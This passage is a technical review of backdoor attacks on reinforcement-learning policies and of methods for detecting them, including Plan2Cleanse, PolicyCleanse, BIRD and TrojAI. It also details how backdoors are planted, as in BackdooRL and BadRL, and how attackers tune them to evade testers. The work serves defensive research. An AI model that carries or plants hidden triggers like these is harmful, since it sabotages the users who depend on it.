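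These methods use either the network's internals or recordings of the trigger in action. A tester with black-box access to a policy that has never failed could try random patches, but almost none would work. Rare-event simulation is a family of techniques for reaching such unlikely outcomes in stages.

One standard version, called splitting, starts with 1,000 random patches and scores each by how close it comes to producing the target output. It keeps the best 100, makes slightly changed copies to bring the number back to 1,000, and accepts only copies that score at least as well as the worst of the 100. Each round therefore reaches a level that only about one in ten patches from the previous level would reach. After six rounds, the search has used several thousand tests to find patches that random sampling would produce about once in a million tries.

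Le Roux, Kallas and Furon applied rare-event simulation to backdoors in 2024 with a method called REStore. *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) reports that REStore recovers triggers by random sampling and needs neither the model's weights nor clean data. However, REStore was designed for classifiers, many of which return a probability for each label, and this gives the search a score that can rise in small steps. A policy that returns only an action gives much less guidance. A tester could count how many saved observations lead to the target action once the patch is added, but that count may stay near zero until the patch is almost right.

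### Removing a trigger without finding it

A projection defence by Bharti and colleagues (2022) filters every observation before the policy receives it. The tester first collects clean observations and calculates the directions in which they vary most, u₁ to u_d. These directions span the "safe subspace" E. *Cooperative Backdoor Attack in Decentralized Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (2024) gives the projection onto it as

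Proj_E = u₁u₁ᵀ + u₂u₂ᵀ + … + u_du_dᵀ.

Suppose each observation is two numbers, and only the first varies in clean play. A trigger that adds (0, 5) turns the observation (3, 0) into (3, 5), and the projection restores (3, 0). If the trigger adds (2, 5), the projection returns (5, 0), so part of the trigger gets through. The guarantee therefore requires that the trigger have no component in the safe subspace. A patch in a corner that is always black satisfies this, but a patch in an area that the ball crosses may not.

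*ORAN-DEFEND* (2026) makes the same assumption for policies that control mobile networks, and reports full recovery with as few as eight clean states. Results on Breakout have varied far more. In the BIRD experiments, the projection reduced the clean score from 298 to 142, perhaps because it also removed useful details of the game. Yuan and colleagues tried several settings and got a score of 2.5, compared with 28.6 for SHINE. In the 2026 comparison below, the filtered policy kept 94% of its clean score. The tests used different policies and episode lengths, and the testers may also have kept different numbers of directions.

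### The 2026 Atari comparison

Chen, Chin and colleagues compared Neural Cleanse, BIRD and the projection with their own method, Plan2Cleanse, which uses tree search to find triggers and plan safer actions. They used SleeperNets to plant backdoors triggered by small square patches. In the poisoned games, the patch appeared at a rate of 25% in Pong and 20% in Breakout. Each Pong episode ended after one point, so the score ranged from −1 to 1.

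| Defence | Pong, poisoned | Pong, clean | Breakout, poisoned | Breakout, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.033 | 1.000 | 16.25 | 22.93 |
| Neural Cleanse | −0.037 | 0.867 | 6.45 | 8.22 |
| BIRD | 0.960 | 0.960 | 19.90 | 19.90 |
| Projection | 0.973 | 0.973 | 21.46 | 21.46 |
| Plan2Cleanse | 0.950 | 1.000 | 20.50 | 22.93 |

On Breakout, Neural Cleanse lowered the policy's score more than the backdoor did. The repaired policy scored 8.22 even when the patch never appeared, while the undefended policy scored 16.25 under attack. The other three defences had similar scores.

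BIRD and the projection each have the same scores and standard deviations in clean and poisoned games. That could happen if the patch had no effect on the defended policies and the games used the same random numbers, but such an exact match would be remarkable for a retrained network. *BehaviorGuard* separately retested BIRD in 2026, and the repaired policies averaged more than 400 on Breakout in both clean and poisoned games, though the two averages were not identical.

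The scores in the table don't measure how accurately a method recovered the trigger. The projection has the highest poisoned score in both games, but it recovers no trigger. BIRD also did well even though the SleeperNets reward should undermine its search, so its retraining may have succeeded with an inaccurate patch.

Plan2Cleanse finds only the trigger's approximate position. It divides the screen into 49 cells and fills in one cell at a time to match its surroundings. If filling in exactly one of the cells changes the policy's action, that cell receives a vote. In a separate test with four patch designs, between 70% and 94% of the votes went to the correct region, though one design produced only 15 votes. A clean policy shown the patch produced 18 votes, half of them for a single cell, so the share of votes distinguished the policies better than the number of votes did.

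Chen, Chin and colleagues had planned to include SHINE. They ran its official code, matched its trigger rates, tuned its settings and exchanged several emails with its first author, but could not reproduce the published results. Their account does not show which step failed, so the fault could lie in the code, the settings or the backdoored policies. *PolicyGuard* (2026) also ran SHINE from its public code, but used it to classify individual steps as triggered or clean, which does not test the retraining results. Until another group reproduces those results, SHINE's near-perfect trigger recovery is weaker evidence than it appears.

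### Triggers that are not patches

A formula that pastes a fixed pattern over part of an image cannot describe every trigger. In one of the backdoors that Ashcraft and Karra planted in Atari Boxing, the policy takes the game's memory as input instead of the screen. The trigger multiplies every number by 10 and keeps the remainder after division by 255, so 20 becomes 200 and 30 becomes 45. No fixed pattern reproduces this, because the change depends on the original value. BIRD's perturbation can depend on the state, but its size penalty disfavours triggers that change the whole observation.

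BIRD's roughness penalty, R₂, is higher for scattered triggers than for compact ones of the same size. For example, a trigger might consist of nine pixels, away from the edge of the screen, that each differ from their surroundings by 1. If they form a solid 3 × 3 square, 12 of their sides face unchanged pixels, so R₂ = 12. If they are isolated dots, all 36 sides do, so R₂ = 36 and the penalty is three times as large.

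Composite triggers, which need several parts at once, can also defeat the voting in Plan2Cleanse. Suppose a backdoor requires marks in two separate cells. Covering either cell would restore the normal action, and the method would discard the frame because two cells had this effect. It would also discard the frame if either mark were enough on its own, because covering one would change nothing. Similarly, *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) concludes that Neural Cleanse can detect only a single, small trigger that never varies.

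Some of these triggers may be hard to plant. The BIRD team tried to train a backdoor whose patch changed shape and position, but in Space Invaders the backdoor lowered the average return only from 580 to 510 in an untargeted attack and to 445 in a targeted one. Yuan and colleagues had similar trouble on Pong. Both groups were developing defences, and a determined attacker might do better.

In-distribution triggers are even harder to reconstruct as patches. To reproduce the Breakout trigger described earlier, the optimiser would have to erase the real ball and draw another consistently across several frames. The projection would let this trigger through, because the ball's ordinary movements help define the safe subspace. According to Chen, Chin and colleagues, the method in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (2024) looks for unusual neuron activity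 instead of a pattern in the image, and it requires both the network's internals and clean data.

Other triggers consist of an opponent's movements. BIRD and SHINE can handle simple cases because the observation includes numbers describing the opponent's body. Yuan and colleagues used an opponent standing still for a few steps as the trigger, and SHINE recovered that behaviour with scores of at least 0.93, again from episodes in which the trigger had already worked. Without such episodes, a tester has to find the right sequence of moves, and no single observation contains the whole sequence.

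## Searching for action sequences that activate a backdoor

When a trigger consists of an opponent's moves, a tester can take the opponent's place and search for a sequence of moves that makes the policy fail. For a simulated humanoid with 17 joints, a sequence of ten time steps contains 170 numbers.

### BackdooRL: one network that can win or fail

In *BACKDOORL*, Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021) planted backdoors of this kind in policies for two-player robot games. In Run to Goal, two robots face each other and race to opposite finish lines. In You Shall Not Pass, one robot tries to run past another, and in Sumo each tries to make the other fall. The players are humanoids or four-legged "ants" with eight joints. The attacker cannot edit the victim's observations, but those observations include the opponent's body, so the opponent can activate the backdoor by moving in a certain way.

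The attacker first trains a policy to lose quickly. It maximises

Σ γᵗ(c − rₜ),

where rₜ is the ordinary reward and c is a negative constant that makes every extra time step costly. In Run to Goal with humanoids, this policy lost after 54 steps on average, compared with 110 for a robot that did nothing.

The attacker then writes a program that follows a winning policy until the opponent performs the trigger and the losing policy after that. The program plays many games, and a new network learns to imitate its actions. The recorded games leave out the variable that tracks whether the trigger has occurred, so the network has to recognise the trigger from its observations. Someone inspecting the program could spot the switch between the two policies, but the network contains only weights.

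The victim has to keep failing after the opponent returns to normal play, so Wang and colleagues use an LSTM, a type of network that carries memory from one time step to the next. Because this memory fades, the losing policy has to lose quickly.

They used standing still as the trigger. The table shows how often each policy won.

| Game | Clean policy | Backdoored policy, no trigger | Backdoored policy, trigger |
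|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal, ants | 51.0% | 49.9% | 23.8% |
| Run to Goal, humanoids | 47.4% | 47.1% | 9.9% |
| You Shall Not Pass, humanoids | 49.5% | 49.9% | 17.0% |
| Sumo, humanoids | 35.5% | 28.1% | 10.9% |

The backdoor sometimes causes a tie rather than a loss. In Run to Goal with humanoids, the trigger raised the share of ties from under 1% to 69%, and the share of losses fell from 52% to 21%. An oracle that counted only losses would have rated the policy as safer with the trigger than without it.

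Longer triggers usually did more damage. The ant won 40.9% of games after a 5-step trigger but only 5.0% after a 100-step one. Further training on normal games weakened the backdoor in three of the four environments without removing it, probably because normal games rarely contain the trigger.

### PolicyCleanse: training an opponent to find the trigger

Guo, Li and colleagues (2022), in *PolicyCleanse*, train a probing opponent whose reward is the negative of the target policy's reward. The target's weights stay fixed, and the tester does not need to see them. Each training episode has two phases:

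- **Performing.** The opponent acts for 10 steps against a humanoid or 40 against an ant, and earns the negative of the target's reward at each step.
- **Observing.** The opponent stays idle for 50 steps while the method adds up the target's reward. The opponent receives a bonus of 1,000 if the target does unusually badly and a penalty of 1,000 if it does not.

The second phase is necessary because a triggered robot's reward may take dozens of steps to drop noticeably. A humanoid counts as doing unusually badly if it falls. An ant counts as doing so if its total reward is low enough to give an anomaly index of 4. The index is calculated with the median-based method from Neural Cleanse, using 500 episodes against an idle opponent.

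The starting state can affect whether a backdoor activates, so Guo and colleagues train a separate opponent for each of 500 random seeds. They mainly measure the share of seeds for which the opponent finds an action sequence that activates a backdoor. They classify a policy as backdoored if the search succeeds for even one seed.

Under this rule, detection is much more likely than success on any single seed. For some ant backdoors, the search succeeded in only about 12% of seeds after 2,000 rounds of training. If the seeds were independent, running 25 would still give a 95% chance of at least one success. Guo and colleagues tested 50 backdoored and 50 clean policies for each combination of robot type and game, and classified them all correctly. By the rule of three, zero false alarms among 50 clean policies means the false-alarm rate for each combination is below about 6%.

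The sequences that the opponent learned often differed from the attacker's trigger, although they made the target's reward fall in a similar way.

### Plan2Cleanse: searching a tree of opponent actions

Plan2Cleanse, which Chen and colleagues published in May 2026, searches for sequences without training an opponent. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, as adaptive stress testing does, but each branch of the tree is an opponent action. It also ignores how likely a sequence is, which makes sense because an attacker can perform any sequence on purpose.

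The search repeats the first four of these steps until it has used its budget:

1. Follow the tree from the starting state to a point where it can add an opponent action.
2. Choose the new action. With probability ω, draw it at random from all possible actions. Otherwise, draw it from the area around the best action tried at that point.
3. Run the simulator with this action and the target policy's response, then continue to a fixed depth. The score is the negative of the target's return.
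4. Pass the score back up the tree.
5. Replay the best sequences and keep those that make the target fail again.

The "area around the best action" is a Voronoi cell, which contains every action closer to the best one than to any other action tried at the same point. If an action is a single number and the search has tried 0.2 and 0.7, their cells meet halfway, at 0.45. Trying more actions near the best one shrinks the cell and makes the sampling finer. With 17 joints, the boundaries are hard to calculate directly. *Voronoi Progressive Widening* (2020) recommends drawing candidates from a bell curve centred on the best action and rejecting any that fall outside its cell.

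The score of action a in state s combines the target's immediate reward r with the best result found after the next state, s′:

Q(s, a) = −r + γ × max Q(s′, a′).

The maximum covers all the opponent actions a′ that the search has tried in s′. With this rule, called a max-backup, one very damaging continuation is enough to give the first action a high score, even if all the others are harmless.

Here is an invented example with two time steps, actions between 0 and 1, and γ = 1. The target normally earns 5 points per step. The trigger is an action near 0.8 followed by one near 0.3.

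| Trial | First action | Second action | Target's rewards | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 5, 5 | −10 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 4, 5 | −9 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 3, 5 | −8 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 3, 5 | −8 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 3, −20 | 17 |

The first two trials draw their first actions at random. The action 0.7 makes the target stumble slightly and gets the better score, so its cell runs from 0.45 to 1. Trial 3 draws 0.8 from that cell and scores higher still. Trials 4 and 5 keep 0.8 and try 0.9 and 0.3 as second actions. The target falls after 0.3 and loses 20 points, so 0.3 scores 20 and the max-backup raises the score of 0.8 to −3 + 20 = 17. If the search averaged the scores of 0.9 and 0.3 instead, 0.8 would score only −3 + (−5 + 20)/2 = 4.5. Plan2Cleanse then replays the sequence 0.8, 0.3 and accepts it if the target falls again.

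Max-backup has a weakness in environments with chance events. If the target slips once for an unrelated reason, the sequence keeps its high score. *Voronoi Progressive Widening* notes that the earlier tree version of this sampling method covered only deterministic problems, where such accidents cannot happen. The replay step is therefore essential to Plan2Cleanse.

### Detection rates

Chen and colleagues compared Plan2Cleanse with PolicyCleanse and random search. They planted the backdoors with BackdooRL's method, using ten policies per environment. Some triggers were hand-designed movements, such as bending a particular limb, and others were random sequences. Each method ran on 500 seeds with up to 1,000 episodes per seed.

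Two of the environments were versions of Run to Goal, one with ants and one with humanoids. In the third, a policy assigns phones to base stations in a simulated mobile network. The attacker controls one phone, whose signal measurements carry the trigger. Chen and colleagues divided the network backdoors into three groups by how readily they respond to their trigger. The table shows the percentage of seeds in which each method found a sequence that worked.

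| Backdoored policy | Random search | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 58.6% | 59.5% | 94.6% |
| Humanoid | 3.0% | 60.9% | 99.7% |
| Mobile network, almost always responds | 1.3% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Mobile network, sometimes responds | 2.0% | 48.4% | 90.6% |
| Mobile network, rarely responds | 1.5% | 12.1% | 73.5% |

The same policies never met the failure criteria without a trigger. Plan2Cleanse also found no triggers when Chen and colleagues ran the full search on clean policies.

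On Humanoid, the main benefit of guided search was that it needed far fewer episodes. If every random episode has the same chance of success, random search's rate of 3.0% per 1,000 episodes means one success in about 33,000 episodes. Random search would still succeed in about 15 of the 500 seeds, though. Under PolicyCleanse's rule that one success is enough, a tester with the full budget would therefore have caught a typical Humanoid backdoor without guidance.

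On Ant, random search did almost as well as PolicyCleanse, with about one success in 1,100 episodes, probably because the backdoors were easy to activate. Chen and colleagues suggest that the ant's movements are more constrained, which gives random actions a reasonable chance of activating the backdoor. A loose failure threshold is a less likely explanation. A sequence counts as a trigger on Ant if it lowers the return by more than four scaled median deviations, compared with 500 random sequences. If returns were normally distributed, ordinary variation would pass this threshold in about 3% of seeds, far below the observed 58.6%. If extreme returns were more common, ordinary variation could pass it more often, but then the search should also have produced false alarms on clean ants.

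*PolicyCleanse* did not test random search on backdoored policies. Random actions do nearly as well as PolicyCleanse on Ant, so its success there is little evidence that training an opponent helps. PolicyCleanse also had a smaller budget here than in its original evaluation, where it reached about 80% on Humanoid with 3,000 episodes per seed.

Plan2Cleanse used an average of 46 environment steps per trigger on Humanoid and 384 on Ant, compared with 765 and 1,296 for PolicyCleanse. The Humanoid average is probably low because it includes many variants that the search found quickly once it had one success. Finding the first trigger likely took more steps, since 46 steps is fewer than five 10-step sequences and the search begins with random actions, which almost never work on Humanoid.

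### Why rarely responding backdoors are harder to find

In the mobile network, PolicyCleanse's success rate fell from 94.9% to 12.1% as the backdoors became less responsive, while Plan2Cleanse's fell from 93.6% to 73.5%. The max-backup may explain much of this difference. Suppose the right sequence lowers the target's return by 100 points, but only one time in ten. Over 20 attempts, the average drop is about 10 points, which a probing opponent may be unable to distinguish from noise. The chance of seeing the full drop at least once is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, and a max-backup preserves that result.

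If a real trigger activates the backdoor only one time in ten, a strict replay test will usually reject it, so the tester needs to replay each candidate many times.

Random search found backdoors at similar rates in all three groups, which is puzzling because it should find a backdoor less often if the backdoor usually fails to activate when triggered. The groups may also have differed in how rare their triggers were. Results varied considerably among the policies that rarely responded to their triggers, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points for Plan2Cleanse.

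### What the success rates depend on

A search can find a trigger only if it covers the channel that carries it. Plan2Cleanse controlled the robot or phone that carried the trigger, but for the Atari patches in the previous section, it had to search screen regions. A tester who has two equally plausible channels and time to search only one should expect a success rate of about 50% on Humanoid, even if searching the right channel succeeds 99.7% of the time.

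Plan2Cleanse searched 10 steps ahead on Humanoid and 60 on Ant. Its detection rate rose with depth up to a moderate value and then levelled off, so the exact depth matters little once it is large enough. A suitable range is harder to choose without examples. Guo and colleagues set the length of their performing phase partly by studying other backdoored policies, which a tester examining an unknown policy may not have. Their 10-step searches still activated humanoid backdoors trained with 25-step triggers, so a sequence can activate a backdoor without containing the whole trigger.

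The search also has to start in a suitable state. In Sumo, Wang and colleagues had to delay the trigger by about 60 time steps because a fall before the robots touch counts as a tie. Plan2Cleanse can start from any state the simulator can restore, but each extra starting state requires another search.

Plan2Cleanse's score rises only when the target's return falls. In the mobile network, it found triggers in 72% of seeds when the phones were far from the base station, compared with 40% for PolicyCleanse. Near the station, the strong normal signal masked the backdoor's effect, and the two methods performed about equally. A SleeperNets backdoor with a harmless target action would barely change the score. The tester can replace return with another measure of failure, such as whether the agent falls over.

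Guo and colleagues tested backdoors that made the target fail more slowly. These could escape PolicyCleanse, but they were also much less effective.

Plan2Cleanse's detection rate stayed nearly the same when Chen and colleagues added random noise to the reward, and when they gave the target a reward only at the end of the game, based on whether it won or lost. The end-of-game result is surprising on Humanoid because the losing humanoid in *BACKDOORL* took about 54 steps to lose, so most 10-step sequences should have received the same score of zero. Either the simulations ran past the search depth, or something other than the reward helped the search.

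On Humanoid, any opponent sequence that made the target fall counted as a trigger, whether or not it resembled the planted one. This makes the search easier because it can succeed anywhere in a region of similar sequences, not just at one exact sequence. The effect is probably largest on Ant, where so many sequences work that random search succeeds in over half the seeds.

This definition could also count failures that nobody planted. *Adversarial Policies* (2019) demonstrated opponents that beat clean policies in You Shall Not Pass, a game that differs from Run to Goal only in how a player wins. The lack of detections on clean policies is therefore important evidence that the sequences in these experiments activated backdoors.

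Chen and colleagues also measured how closely the sequences that Plan2Cleanse found matched the planted triggers. On Humanoid, their average distance from the planted trigger was 2.5, compared with 3.7 for an opponent's normal movements, so the search got closer to the trigger but did not reproduce it. Random sequences would have been a more demanding comparison, because some of the planted triggers were themselves random and may differ from normal movement for that reason alone.

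Plan2Cleanse then uses these sequences to protect the policy. When the opponent's actions resemble one of them, Plan2Cleanse simulates several hundred alternative responses and picks the best. This raised the Humanoid policy's win rate under attack from 34.7% to 53.3%. A clean policy won only 47.0%, so part of the gain probably came from the extra planning. The gain is therefore weak evidence that the search identified the trigger accurately.

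A network that learns a trigger from examples may also respond to similar sequences, and these partial successes can guide a search. A backdoor written as explicit code can instead require an exact match. *PolicyGuard* tested PolicyCleanse on backdoors that use an "if" statement to switch to a separate losing policy. PolicyCleanse's average score for distinguishing triggered time steps from normal ones was 0.718 on learned backdoors but 0.503 on these, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The scores are for individual time steps, so they can't be compared with the success rates per seed.

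*PolicyGuard* attributes the failure to such backdoors bypassing the policy's learned weights. But PolicyCleanse never reads those weights, so a more likely reason is that an almost correct sequence has no effect. In the two-step example, the target would then earn 5 points per step in all of the first four trials, and the scores would give the search no basis for choosing 0.8 over 0.2. Wang and colleagues rejected explicit switches because a user could find them by inspecting the program, but a tester who can reach a policy only through an online interface cannot do this.

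## How often search reaches injected triggers and natural failures

No published study appears to have run MDPFuzz, CureFuzz or any other general-purpose fuzzer on policies with planted backdoors. The measurements come from two separate groups of experiments, one using fuzzers to look for natural failures in ordinary policies and the other using purpose-built searches to look for triggers in policies that the researchers had backdoored themselves. The tasks, budgets and definitions of success differ, so any comparison is rough.

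### The two sets of hit rates

The average number of episodes per hit gives both groups a common scale. For natural failures, it is 1 divided by the share of tests that ended in a crash. For backdoors, Chen and colleagues report the share S of searches that found a working trigger within 1,000 episodes. If every episode has the same chance of success, the average number of episodes per hit is about

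1,000 / (−ln(1 − S)).

On Humanoid, random search has S = 3.0%, which gives about 33,000 episodes per hit, while Plan2Cleanse has S = 99.7%, which gives about 170. The table applies the same conversion to the other backdoors and adds the natural failures that Kang and colleagues measured. In the table, "guided search" means the updated MDPFuzz for natural failures and Plan2Cleanse for backdoors.

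| Target of the search | Episodes per hit, random search | Episodes per hit, guided search | Gain from guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar, natural crash | 110 | 76 | 1.4 times |
| BipedalWalker, natural crash | 55 | 30 | 1.8 times |
| CARLA, natural crash | 15 | 7 | 2.3 times |
| Ant, backdoor | 1,100 | 340 | 3.3 times |
| Humanoid, backdoor | 33,000 | 170 | 190 times |
| Mobile network, backdoor that almost always responds | 76,000 | 360 | 210 times |
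| Mobile network, backdoor that sometimes responds | 49,000 | 420 | 120 times |
| Mobile network, backdoor that rarely responds | 66,000 | 750 | 88 times |

Guidance helped far more with most of the backdoors than with the natural failures, probably because those backdoors were rarer rather than because they were injected. Guidance can help little when failures are common, but much more with a backdoor that fires once in 33,000 episodes or with a rare natural failure. For example, the failure predictor of Uesato and colleagues gave a gain of more than 3,000 times for the humanoid's falls.

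The two halves of the table also use different measures. Kang and colleagues counted every distinct crash in 12 hours, while Chen and colleagues recorded only whether each search succeeded. A BipedalWalker test can last 300 time steps, but the Humanoid search looks only 10 steps ahead. The assumption of a constant chance of success suits random search better than guided search, which should improve as it learns, so the guided figures for backdoors are only rough estimates.

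Whether a search reaches a trigger depends more on what the testers knew in advance than on any of these factors. Chen and colleagues set up their searches to control the opponent or phone that carried the trigger. A fuzzer that varied only the robots' starting positions would probably have found no failures, since the policies never failed without a trigger.

### Whether the search space contains the trigger

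Four environments from TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on hidden backdoors, show how much depends on what the tester varies. According to Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's final report, the evaluation team wanted triggers unlike the image patches it was already using elsewhere. Ashcraft and colleagues describe the results:

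- **LavaWorld.** An agent crosses a grid to reach a green square. A line of deadly lava with one gap lies in its way. The agent sees the 7 × 7 block of squares in front of it, and three numbers describe each square. The trigger multiplies all these numbers by a constant or adds a constant to them, and keeps the remainder after division by 256. The backdoored agent then walks into the lava.
- **Randomized LavaWorld.** Ten separate lava squares lie at random positions on an 11 × 11 grid. The trigger is a cross of five lava squares, and the backdoored agent steps into one of them.
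- **Colorful Memory.** The agent sees a ball or a key in its starting room, walks down a corridor and has to turn towards the matching object. The trigger is a pattern of wall colours at the end of the corridor, in the starting room or in both. The backdoored agent picks the wrong object. The pattern is out of view by the time it gets there, so the network has to remember both the object and the trigger.
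- **Modified Safety Gymnasium.** A wheeled robot drives to a green circle and avoids a red one while blocks wander around it. The trigger is a pair of blocks that stay at a fixed distance and fixed angles from the robot, for example one on each side. The backdoored robot drives to the red circle.

A fuzzer that varies the layout can arrange lava in a cross or repaint the walls, but it cannot produce a scaled observation. Values in an ordinary LavaWorld observation run from 0 to 10, as Reese and colleagues explain. Scaling adds 20 to each, so every value is at least 20.

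The trigger used by Ashcraft and colleagues, which scales or shifts the observations, is one of the easiest to find if a tester thinks of trying such changes. They drew their multipliers from the whole numbers between 10 and 24 and their added constants from those between 20 and 200, which gives 15 + 181 = 196 possible triggers. The backdoored agents entered the lava in 98% of triggered episodes, so a few episodes per candidate would be enough. Clean agents may also behave strangely when every observed value is far out of range, but Ashcraft and colleagues give no figure for this, so the false-alarm rate of such a test is unknown.

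The controls that a simulator offers can also make a trigger easy to find. In an earlier version of LavaWorld by Ashcraft and Karra, the trigger appears when an extra line of three lava squares forms a cross or a "T" with the main line. The function that starts each episode lets a tester set the positions of both lines and the gap. On a 9 × 9 grid, there are at most 2 × 9 × 9 = 162 ways to place the main line and its gap, and 2 × 7 × 9 = 126 ways to place the extra line, so a tester could run all 20,412 combinations. The backdoored agent went to the trigger in 94 of 100 triggered test episodes, so an exhaustive test would almost certainly expose the backdoor.

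In Safety Gymnasium, a tester has to control the blocks throughout the episode to send the robot all the way to the red circle. Choosing the starting layout is not enough, because two blocks placed in the trigger position soon move out of it. The networks in this experiment had no memory, so a match that lasts one time step affects only one action.

### The odds of a chance hit

If the search space contains the trigger, the next consideration is how often it appears by chance. Suppose that each square of a grid holds lava with probability 0.2, independently of the others. The centre of a cross cannot lie on the edge of the agent's view, so a 7 × 7 view has 5 × 5 = 25 possible centres. On average, it contains

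25 × 0.2⁵ = 0.008

crosses, or one in every 125 views. If the four corners around the cross also have to be empty, the average falls to 0.008 × 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.003.

Lava is much sparser in the actual environment, which has 10 lava squares among 121. The probability that five particular squares all hold lava is

(10 × 9 × 8 × 7 × 6) / (121 × 120 × 119 × 118 × 117),

or about 1.3 in a million. The grid has 81 possible centres. With the corners empty, about one layout in 12,000 contains a cross. If the outermost squares are walls, which leaves a 9 × 9 area for the lava, the figure is about one in 2,700.

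Random testing could therefore produce a cross within a few tens of thousands of episodes, which is feasible in a simple grid world, but noticing it is harder. The agent sometimes reaches the goal without seeing the cross, so Ashcraft and colleagues placed it in or near the agent's view during training. The backdoored agents' success rate on ordinary layouts rounds to 100%, which allows a failure rate of up to 0.5%. At that rate, a tester would see about 60 ordinary failures for every layout with a cross.

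The moving blocks are harder to match. Suppose the network accepts a block within 10 degrees of the required angle, and each block is at the right distance 5% of the time. Either block can fill either position, so the chance of a match at any one time step is

2 × (20/360)² × 0.05² ≈ 1 in 65,000.

An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, so a match would occur in no more than about 1.5% of episodes and would usually last only a moment. Two blocks moving at random would almost never stay in the formation long enough to change where the robot ends up.

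Image patches are the hardest triggers to find by trying pixel values at random. A patch of nine pixels with 256 grey levels each has 256⁹, or about 4.7 × 10²¹, possible patterns, even when the tester knows where the patch goes. Trying them all at a million per second would take about 150 million years.

A good guess about the form of the trigger makes the search much smaller. A 3 × 3 patch of a single grey level has only 256 versions and fits in 82 × 82 = 6,724 positions on an 84 × 84 screen, which makes about 1.7 million combinations. The tester can paste each one onto saved frames without running the game. Restricting the search to solid squares helps far more than any improvement to the search algorithm could, but only if the attacker used a solid square.

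### Why approximate triggers are easier to hit

These odds assume that the network responds only to the exact trigger. Learned backdoors often respond to similar inputs too, which gives the search more inputs that can reveal the backdoor. Ashcraft and colleagues saw this in Colorful Memory, where their backdoored agents often picked the wrong object when the trigger was absent, especially when the random wall colours resembled it.

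Each square in the nine-square pattern has five wrong colours, so 9 × 5 = 45 patterns differ from the trigger in exactly one square, and 36 × 5² = 900 differ in exactly two. The table shows the odds if the backdoor still activates with a given number of wrong squares.

| Wrong squares tolerated | Patterns that activate the backdoor | Chance per random episode | Random episodes for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
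| 0 | 1 | 1 in 10,077,696 | about 30 million |
| 1 | 46 | 1 in 219,000 | about 660,000 |
| 2 | 946 | 1 in 10,700 | about 32,000 |
| 3 | 11,446 | 1 in 880 | about 2,600 |

Tolerance makes an even larger difference for a patch. If the trigger works with any grey level within 32 of the right one, each pixel has 65 acceptable values, and the chance that a random patch in the right place activates it rises to (65/256)⁹, or about one in 230,000.

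An attacker can reduce this tolerance to avoid misfires. Ashcraft and colleagues reduced misfires by making half of the clean training environments "close-to-trigger" environments, in which the walls show the trigger with a few squares changed and the agent earns its reward for behaving normally. They did this to improve the agents' performance, but the same training would also make the trigger harder for a tester to find.

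Precise triggers can also be hard to plant. Only 99 of 741 backdoored networks in Randomized LavaWorld (13%) reached a 95% success rate with the trigger present, compared with 239 of 240 in Safety Gymnasium. This gives users very little protection, because an attacker needs only one network that works.

### Sloped and flat search scores

Guided search works only if the score changes before the search reaches the failure. For the nine-square pattern, this can make the difference between a hundred tests and ten million. Suppose the return fell slightly with every correct square. A search could change one square at random to one of its five other colours, and keep the change if the return fell. With k squares wrong, such a change corrects one with probability (k/9) × (1/5) = k/45, so the next correction takes 45/k tests on average. Starting with eight wrong squares, the whole search would take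 about

45 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/8) ≈ 122 tests.

If the return changed only when all nine squares were right, the score would be flat, and the search would do no better than random sampling.

A backdoor that tolerates some errors falls between these cases. Suppose the agent occasionally picks the wrong object when two squares of the pattern are wrong, and does so more often as the pattern gets closer to the trigger. Random sampling would reach such a pattern after about 11,000 episodes. From there, the search can use the misfire rate to tell which changes bring the pattern closer, so the last two corrections take only about 45/2 + 45 ≈ 68 changes, each repeated often enough to measure the rate. Close-to-trigger training removes this signal near the trigger.

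Chen and colleagues' results suggest that, for the robot backdoors, the search score improved as action sequences got closer to the trigger. Plan2Cleanse could hardly have beaten random search by such a margin on Humanoid if almost correct sequences had no effect. They acknowledge that tree search can miss rare triggers, and suggest repeating it with different random seeds. This helps if some runs start close enough to the trigger for the score to guide them, but if the score doesn't change with closeness to the trigger, repetition only adds more random samples.

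A slope may also be visible only from inside the network. Suppose a partial trigger raises the probability of the target action from 0.1% to 0.3%. A white-box tester can read this change directly, but a black-box tester who sees only the chosen actions would need about 4,000 runs with each input to distinguish the two rates reliably. Gradient-based trigger inversion follows such internal slopes. Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitive rounds, a judgement that covers image and language models as well as policies.

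Natural failures often have near misses around them, and the scores of those near misses can guide search toward the failure. But scores can be flat around natural failures as well as injected ones. In Cart Pole, for example, changes in return did not guide search toward the natural failures.

### Attacks designed to pass testing

An attacker can also design a backdoor with the tester in mind. Cui, Han and colleagues, in *BadRL*, add the trigger only where it does the most damage. They define the attack value of a state s as

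V_A(s) = Q*(s, π*(s)) − Q*(s, a†),

where Q* is the expected return under the best policy, π*(s) is that policy's action and a† is the attacker's target action. In Breakout, a wrong move at the start of the game has a low attack value because the player has time to recover. A wrong move just before the ball reaches the paddle has a high one. BadRL poisons a state only if its attack value ranks near the top of those recorded so far.

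BadRL also adjusts the patch so that learning the backdoor changes the network's weights in much the same direction as learning the game. The attack therefore needed to alter only 0.002% to 0.003% of training steps, about a tenth of TrojDRL's share. On four Atari games, the policies kept 94% to 100% of a normal policy's performance without the trigger and lost 76% to 100% of it when the trigger appeared in fewer than 5% of states. Neural Cleanse failed to locate the patch, and the projection defence failed to disable it.

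An attacker who uses the trigger in only a few frames is less likely to be noticed after deployment, but a tester can paste patches onto as many frames as they like. The attacker's choice of states may be a bigger obstacle for the tester. During training, BadRL attached the trigger only to states where a competent player would choose one particular action and where a mistake would be serious. If the backdoor responds only in such states, a tester could paste the correct patch onto an ordinary frame and see no change in the policy's behavior. In Breakout, the attacker used the trigger in 0.47% of states, or about one frame in 210.

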